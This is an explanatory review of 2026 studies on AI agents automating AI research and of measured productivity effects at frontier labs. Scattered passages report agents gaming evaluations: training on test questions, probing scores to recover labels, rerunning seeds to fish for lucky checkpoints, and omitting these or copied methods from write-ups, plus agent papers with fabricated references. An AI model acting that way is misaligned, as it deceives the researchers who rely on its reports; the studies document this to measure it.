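The human teams that post-train official models use thousands of GPU-hours, compared with ten for the agent. But those teams were trying to make models that are good at many things, while each agent had to improve only one score. That largely explains how an agent got Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL when Google's own version scored 67%. Agents are still furthest behind in contest mathematics and creative writing. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or submitting a downloaded official model. Rank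 and colleagues gave any run caught doing this the base model's score.

How people organise the agents noticeably affects their scores. TrainExplorer's developers noticed that an agent usually picks a familiar training method and only adjusts the details. They gave theirs a library of more than 300 papers and made it change one component at a time, to show which changes helped. With the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, this raised the overall score from 31.7% to 39.0%, the highest in their comparison.

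These scores will probably keep rising, partly because researchers now train agents on tasks like these. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces post-training tasks in bulk and collects agents' attempts at them as training data.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this situation by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, including the mistaken ones. They want the strong model to outperform the weaker one.

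The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% has recovered half the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each ran its own experiments, but they shared findings on a forum and could copy one another's code. After a combined 800 hours, they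 had recovered 97% of the gap. In the example above, the student would score 64.6% with the researchers' best method and 79.4% with the agents'.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One, which recovered 68%, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then more gently on all of them. Others relied on patterns in the strong model's internal activity. Several took approaches the researchers had expected to fail.

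The agents cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour each. Anthropic paid researchers $150 an hour in a later study, and at that rate $18,000 would buy 120 hours of work, about what two people put in over seven eight-hour days. The agents therefore got a much better result for about the same money. However, the people only tuned existing methods, while the agents started with those methods and could invent new ones. A human team with the same freedom might have done much better than 23%.

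The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked, which let them pick methods that happened to suit the test. Some worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new data. Both worked in mathematics, but only the best one worked in coding. The other failed there because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was worse for code.

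Wen and colleagues took a method that had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models and applied it to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they extracted Sonnet's judgements poorly, since they tried only one way of doing it. But they also think agents tend to find methods that exploit peculiarities of the particular models and data they work with.

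People chose the problem and the measure, and gave each agent a different, rather vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches and made slower progress. Agents also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a similar set-up on ten known problems with how models behave (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The problems included sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, invented facts and obeying harmful requests disguised as role-play. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method could use one GPU for about half an hour.

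The agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap to a perfect score that a method had closed, and they took the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, the ordinary average is 27% but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent has to improve results on every benchmark to score above 0. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

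For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though these models were still small. The attempt to apply the weak-to-strong method to Claude Sonnet 4 was less successful.

For the human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents passed that idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, which may be why no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage on three of the seven problems. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 tested methods, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a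 direct comparison. The result is better evidence that testing many ideas beats proposing a few than that agents have better ideas than people. Testing many ideas is also cheap, since an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use.

On average, agents given a human idea to start from did no better or worse than agents without one, in 30 runs of each. This seems to conflict with the weak-to-strong study, where human directions helped. One possible reason is that these agents all began with a survey of published research. In a single run without the survey, the score for sycophancy fell from 29% to 21%. Human ideas may therefore still have influenced the agents through the literature.

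Chen and colleagues also had agents work directly on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released model. So agents can make progress on a large model when they experiment on it directly, but these agents were optimising for that same audit, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many problems outside it.

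### Choosing the measure and paying for the search

In both Anthropic studies, people had to find a measure worth improving. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to other tests, so choosing several quite different benchmarks was an important part of the result. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. METR's recent tests showed that agents are still poor at designing evaluations.

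The other requirement is that each experiment takes little compute. Trying 150 methods at half an hour each takes 75 GPU-hours, but at the scale of DeepSeek's R1-Zero it would take about 15 million. Labs can use agents this way on problems they can study with small models, and on low-compute changes to large ones, but they can't try 150 frontier training runs to find a better one.

Other fields where results can be scored quickly and reliably could use the same method. AI companies have a head start because they already own the benchmarks, small models and GPUs, and because much of their researchers' work is improving a score.

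## Tests of AI agents on open-ended research

In the tests described so far, people had already chosen how to score the work. Researchers often also have to come up with the idea and decide whether the result means anything. In 2026 several groups tested agents on these parts of the job, and the agents did much worse.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval. Agents had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two main models tested had seen the SDPO paper. Each agent had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, 300 times the PostTrainBench allowance. It had to come up with ideas, write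 code, run experiments, interpret results and decide when to stop.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But the method slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from older methods that Sol copied. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

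When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good by luck. The transcripts show that both agents understood this. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also gave long descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on. Owen and Bye had to check every result, which uses up some of the time an agent saves.

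Owen and Bye held the agents to a high standard, because SDPO is a published success and many researchers who try to beat a strong baseline presumably fail and publish nothing. They compared the agents with the paper's result, not with people working under the same limits, so we can't infer from the 15% how far the agents were behind a typical researcher.

The models also had trouble carrying out a known idea well. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and both showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention this, although Astra had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

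*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), an earlier test with a similar design, gave agents the data, scoring code and older methods from five published papers but withheld each paper's new method. An agent running GPT-5 beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 attempts.

### Questions from unpublished papers

Unlike InnovationEval, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without giving them a score to raise. The agents got only the research questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but hadn't yet made public. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new tabular data differ from the data a model was built for. The researchers who wrote the two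 original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use and further credit for GPUs. The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents had little trouble with the engineering. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software fault for them.

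The agents also had reasonable ideas, and their first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with. But they tested each idea on a small dataset, often one they had made up themselves, and dropped it when the test failed. They tried the most ambitious idea first, so this process left them with the weakest. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after 5. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which one author called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

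Another copy of the model reviewed the agents' drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human authors later found, such as hand-picked examples, but listed them alongside minor complaints. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Unlike in InnovationEval, they found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results. If anything, the agents gave up claims too quickly.

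### What it means to pass peer review

Some AI-written papers have done better with reviewers. The best known came from The AI Scientist, a system built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes how the system proposes ideas, discards those too close to existing papers, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results. In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. They scored two of the papers too low for acceptance and gave the third 6, 7 and 6, which was high enough. The team withdrew that paper, as agreed beforehand.

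The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If you sent three average papers to such a workshop, you would expect about two to get in, and the chance of at least one acceptance would be 97% (1 − 0.3³). One acceptance in three is therefore below average, even though people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The result shows that a system built on early-2025 models could occasionally write a paper that passes for an ordinary workshop paper, but not that it could do so reliably.

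Peer review is also a noisy test. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also generate papers cheaply, submit many, and report only the acceptances.

Reviewers don't normally check the code either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of checking it in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. They had three agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics, with very light guidance, for about $9 each. An automatic reviewer scored each manuscript out of 10. Then AI reviewers with access to the code and logs scored it again, and the researchers checked the papers themselves.

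| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that didn't match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |

A reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers about as high as the average human submission to ICLR, at 5.42. But it could hardly tell good papers from bad, since it gave accepted human papers only 0.25 points more than rejected ones, while human reviewers had put them 1.52 points apart. Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers would get into a top conference.

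More computing power didn't help Codex, whose average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it had eight much faster GPUs for the topics that needed them. The tests used spring 2026 models with little guidance, and newer ones would probably do better. The spread between agents suggests that fabrication depends on the model and isn't unavoidable in AI research. Codex was fairly honest but ran small studies, often labelled as pilots.

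### Choosing between proposals

A lab could avoid many of these failures if a model could identify in advance which projects were worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

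Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. The other models scored within that range, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

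Some of the models' errors look fixable. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals had been prompted by the same question.

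The human standard is less reliable than it appears from the 77% figure. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The benchmark keeps the pairs on which experts agree, and most pairs may have no agreed answer for a model to learn. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experts could also be wrong. In the study by Wen, Si and colleagues, which did use real results, the experts did no better than chance. TASTE therefore shows that models don't share experts' preferences, but not necessarily that the models' judgement is worse.

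### Choosing the next step

Anthropic got a more favourable result from its own researchers' work. It reviewed Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher pursued something that led the session off course before it recovered. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which had access to how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

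The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time. Because the test used 129 moments, each figure could be off by about eight points in either direction, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice had turned out badly. Even a mediocre alternative can beat a known mistake, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

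Together, the two figures give a rough overall comparison. If a share *d* of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong moves, the model would win 64*d* + 20(1 − *d*) percent of the time. It would win about 24% of the time if one decision in ten were a detour, and half the time only if about two in three were (*d* ≈ 0.68). Many real decisions are neither, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that researchers were still well ahead overall.

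Another difficulty is that the judge was Claude, which may favour suggestions that resemble its own. The judge also had information about what went wrong after the researcher's choice, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, so the judge couldn't take into account any problems it would have caused. The 20% result shows that the judge doesn't always favour Claude. Since every model was tested on the same 129 moments with the same kind of judge, the rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone.

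### Designing experiments without writing the code

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models are acquiring research taste. It separates designing experiments from coding them. A model or a human expert, as the researcher, describes each experiment in words, and the same coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, carries it out and reports back. The eight tasks include choosing pre-training data and modelling human preferences. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one GPU, with experiments run one at a time.

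At least two experts attempted each task, 24 in all, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

expert's GPU-hours to reach a given score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

The multiplier is the time the expert takes to reach the worse of the two final scores, divided by the time the model takes to reach it. If the expert needs all 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, so models are mainly getting quicker at reaching good results.

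Opus 5.5 may have done much better than the agents in InnovationEval because it is a newer model, but the tasks also differ. TasteVal gives the researcher a ready-made problem and a reliable score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and the data used to compute it for four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance because there were so few tasks, and the experts Opus 5.0 was compared with had been able to see their scores. Still, the drop fits the other results, since models seem to lose much of their advantage when they have to judge their own progress.

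Models also handled noise worse than the best experts. The experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Most of the better ones combined known methods, some modified a known method, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions contained one either; 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one.

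### The dispute over research taste

Clark and Anthropic accept that models are still weak at choosing what to work on, but doubt that this will hold back automation for long. Both think that AI advances mostly through incremental engineering and rarely needs brilliant ideas. Anthropic adds that models may learn to choose well too, as they have learned other things they once couldn't do.

TasteVal supports the argument about brilliant ideas, because Opus 5.5 beat the experts by combining known methods, and the experts had relied on known methods too. The weak-to-strong study also supports it, since some of its agents' successful methods were simple. Clark saw it as a mildly bad sign that AI had in ten years produced no insight comparable to a famous AlphaGo move. AI has since proved several long-open theorems, so that concern is now weaker, at least in mathematics.

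But the agents in the shadow study by Kirgis and colleagues failed because they dropped sensible hypotheses after weak tests, not because they lacked brilliance. Incremental work also requires good judgement about test results, because somebody who scales up a model has to decide whether a small gain is real and which of several possible faults caused a failure. Clark's argument therefore shows that AI research can probably do without genius, but not that it can do without ordinary good judgement.

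It is less clear whether models will learn that judgement. The rise from 51% to 64% and the trend in TasteVal suggest that they are learning some of it, but nearly all models were still close to chance on TASTE. The tests measure different things. Models have improved at choosing the next experiment on a given problem, but there is little sign yet that they have improved at choosing the problem itself, which TasteVal doesn't test.

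One likely reason is that choosing problems is hard to train. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) points out that evidence on whether an idea was good is sparse and arrives long after the idea. A lab could instead reward an agent for writing papers that an AI reviewer scores highly. Kirgis and colleagues think this might work, since their reviewers kept rejecting bad papers, but they had no good papers to test whether the reviewers would accept one. The reviewer that Zhang and colleagues tested gave nearly the same score to accepted and rejected papers, so an agent trained to get high scores from it might mostly learn to write more polished papers.

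Critics also argue that the ability to check results is as scarce as the ability to choose what to work on. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that software tests show whether code behaves as specified, whereas research needs evidence that a claimed result is true. Code is available for 83% of the systems it covers, but the random seeds and records needed to repeat a run exactly are available for only 38%. InnovationEval and the 117 papers are good evidence for the critics' argument, because in both the write-ups looked better than the work.

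Anthropic's own experience also partly supports the critics. The company reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. It responds that setting direction is only a few percent of the work, so each person can direct much more of it. That may well be true, but it is an argument that AI will speed researchers up rather than replace them.

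If judgement is automated last, AI could take over most of the tasks in AI research very early and still automate the whole job later than bookkeeping, where the goals and standards are already set. Senior managers and marketing strategists would have the same protection as researchers, since they also wait a long time to learn whether a decision was right. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at a frontier lab is open-ended research and how much is raising a score that someone has already defined. The more of it is open-ended, the more protection AI researchers would have.

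## Measured effects on people who build AI

Anthropic and OpenAI have published some records of what agents do in their labs from day to day. These records add to the evidence from benchmarks, which can't show how much of a frontier lab's work is open-ended. Anthropic has also asked its researchers how much AI helps them, and METR has tried to measure the effect independently. The results range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold speed-up, mostly because the sources measure different things.

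### Code, tasks and agent hours

Anthropic counts the lines of code its staff merge into the company's shared code. The daily number per contributor was flat from 2021 to 2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa puts it at 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

Claude probably wrote more of the merged code than the roughly 80% that Anthropic attributed to it in May. If people had written the other 20% by hand, each of them would have been writing 1.6 times as much as in 2024 (20% of 8 times as much code). That is hard to believe, given that one employee reported writing no code for about five months. Anthropic says the other 20% includes machine-generated files and some code that Claude wrote but that Anthropic didn't attribute to it in its records.

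The eightfold increase in lines of code, however, almost certainly exaggerates the productivity gain, as Anthropic acknowledges. Lines of code measure quantity, and some of the new code does jobs that nobody would have done before. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic would probably not have paid someone to do it, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of work.

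Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, is meant to cover the whole research job. It is the source of the 26% figure for the share of R&D work that AI completed in August with no more than high-level supervision. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow types. One copy of Claude studied how staff do each type of task and how much AI they use, and another rated the level of automation on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. None of the work reached 5, but AI at least collaborated with people on over 90% of it.

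The rise to 26% was very sudden, since the share was under 1% in February, according to IT之家. However, a small improvement can sharply increase the share of work above a threshold. If much of the work was just below level 4 in the spring, a slight increase in Claude's independence would have moved a lot of it over the threshold. Another weakness is that Claude rated its own contribution.

OpenAI measures how long agents run, and by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. These hours measure activity rather than output. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours each has used three agent-workdays, even if she discards all the results.

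OpenAI also found that experiments per researcher had risen, reaching their highest level in August since tracking began in January 2025. Its available compute had grown a lot over the same period, so agents may not be the main cause. The decline of troubleshooting sessions is better evidence that agents replace some human work. Attendance at these sessions, where staff helped researchers fix problems with their experiments, fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

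People still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and agents did little high-level planning by OpenAI's measure. OpenAI measures the share of agents' tokens used for planning, which could be small even if agents did a fair amount of it, because deciding to drop a project may take one paragraph while writing the code for it takes thousands of lines.

### From a share of the work to a speed-up

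A company can automate most of its research work without progress becoming much faster, because the rest of the work still takes time. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people did. The time needed for the whole job falls from 1 to (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, so the speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does its share instantly, *p*/*s* is zero and the speed-up is 1 / (1 − *p*), the most that automating that share can achieve. Computer scientists call the rule Amdahl's law.

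| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI does it 5 times as fast | Speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3× | 1.35× |
| 50% | 1.7× | 2× |
| 80% | 2.8× | 5× |
| 90% | 3.6× | 10× |
| 95% | 4.2× | 20× |

In the formula, *p* is a share of working time, so Anthropic's figure for code can't be used directly. If an engineer used to spend half her week coding and AI now does 80% of that instantly, *p* is 0.4 and she can work at most 1.67 times as fast.

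Automating 26% of the work would by itself allow a speed-up of only 1.35×, but AI also helps with most of the rest. If it did the 26% instantly and made the other 74% one and a half times as fast, the total speed-up would be about 2×. Modest help across the whole job can therefore speed it up more than fully automating a quarter of it.

Amdahl's law applies only if people keep doing the same mix of work, which Anthropic's code figures make doubtful. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could complete at most twice as many projects and so produce at most twice as much code. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code as before. Either extra code can partly replace thinking and discussion, for instance by letting people test an idea instead of debating it, or much of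 the new code contributes little.

Kwa tried to estimate how much the eightfold increase in code raised research output. In the simplest version of his model, output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else a researcher does. If the amount of other work hasn't changed, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, software developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and 2.1 times as much research. Kwa settled on about 2.5×, but others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI might use 1.5 times as many lines and that about half the code might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times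 as much useful code, or 1.6 times as much research in Kwa's model.

### What researchers estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the question.

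Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that nobody outside the company could tell what "4×" meant. A researcher could reasonably interpret the question in several ways:

- If the company took AI away but everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, would it do equally well?
- Would it do equally well without AI if it had four times as many similar employees?
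- Would last week's work have taken four times as long without AI?

A speedup in the first sense would be by far the most impressive, because extra employees have to coordinate and can't speed up a project that one person must do step by step. The last sense is the easiest to satisfy, since last week's work includes things people did only because AI made them easy. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guessed with low confidence that the figure in the first sense was about 1.55×, or 1.75× for research engineering alone. The company's own staff were better placed to judge, but Redwood's post also reports that well-informed employees seemed to put the figure closer to 1.5× than to 4×.

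Redwood Research also estimated what such a speed-up would do to AI progress. If researchers work *L* times as fast with the same experiment compute, the pace of AI R&D rises to *L*^0.55, because experiments still take time and chips. About a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect, so total progress rises to:

⅔ × *L*^0.55 + ⅓

Progress is about 1.75 times as fast with *L* = 4, but only about 1.2 times as fast with *L* = 1.55. Doubling the pace of progress takes *L* ≈ 5.3. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 fairly plausible, so a true 4× could speed up progress by as little as 1.3× or as much as 2.1×.

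The wording of a survey question can also change the answer. METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI use affected both their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The gap could arise because people spend some of the time they save on less important tasks. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in the 2025 trial.

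METR (2026) similarly criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company used in its February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The answers to all these surveys are probably too high, but it is hard to know by how much.

### Trials with and without AI

A 2025 trial by METR gives reason to distrust developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up. METR recruited experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. This made the two groups of tasks similar on average, so a difference in working time could show the effect of AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

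They thought they were working at about 1.2 times their normal pace, but they were actually working at 0.84 times (1/1.19), so they were too optimistic by a factor of about 1.4. If Anthropic's researchers had been equally wrong in March 2026, their 4× would really have been about 2.8×. But there is no strong reason to expect exactly the same error from Anthropic's researchers, who had much better models and more practice using them. Kwa thinks inexperience explains part of the 2025 result.

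METR began a second trial to see how newer tools had changed the result, but found it hard to get people to work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to take part, even though it paid $50 an hour for work on tasks they chose themselves. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

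Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 75% on the other four, or 36% overall. If she doesn't submit those four because she would hate to do them by hand, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%, even if METR assigns the rest at random. Developers who refuse to take part probably bias the result downward too.

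METR considered the data from the second trial too compromised for a reliable result, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research*. Some people have described the trial as showing that AI now makes developers 18% faster, but METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. The trial is therefore better evidence of how dependent developers have become on AI than of how much faster it makes them.

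Measuring how long tasks take has also become harder because people now run several agents at once, as METR (2026) notes in a progress report. If a developer has agents working on three tasks for the same two hours, you could count each task as taking two hours or 40 minutes, and the measured speed is three times higher with the second figure.

An easier method is to study records of work that people have already done with AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and METR compared this with the time its staff had spent. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5× to 13×. But the transcripts covered only tasks that people had chosen to do with AI, and some of those tasks might never have been worth doing by hand.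 A person who spends a tenth of her time on work that AI makes 13 times as fast works only about 10% faster overall.

None of these studies measured people who train frontier models. The first trial used models from early 2025, so its results are weak evidence of how much AI helps anyone now. It still shows that even experienced programmers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

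METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct outside evidence about a frontier lab, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

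METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3× or 3×.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

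Some of the acceleration is visible only in models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7× to 1.9×. Someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4×. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was and the 1.9× figure too high. Another is that competitors tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with other companies less useful.

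Even if progress has doubled, the cause could be something other than AI, such as a better training method. Reinforcement learning probably had a similar effect in 2024. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, but this is a judgement based on interviews and internal data, without a comparison group that worked without AI.

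Redwood Research's formula gives a rough idea of how much faster researchers would have to work for that estimate to be right. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and AI multiplied that by 1.67. Under the formula, a factor of 1.67 requires researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast. That is much closer to the 4× in Anthropic's March poll than to Redwood Research's guess of 1.55×, although the models had improved in the meantime. Other exponents that Redwood Research considers plausible give answers from 2.7× to 10×, so this doesn't confirm the poll result. It does suggest that METR's estimate and the guess of 1.55× can't both be right for October.

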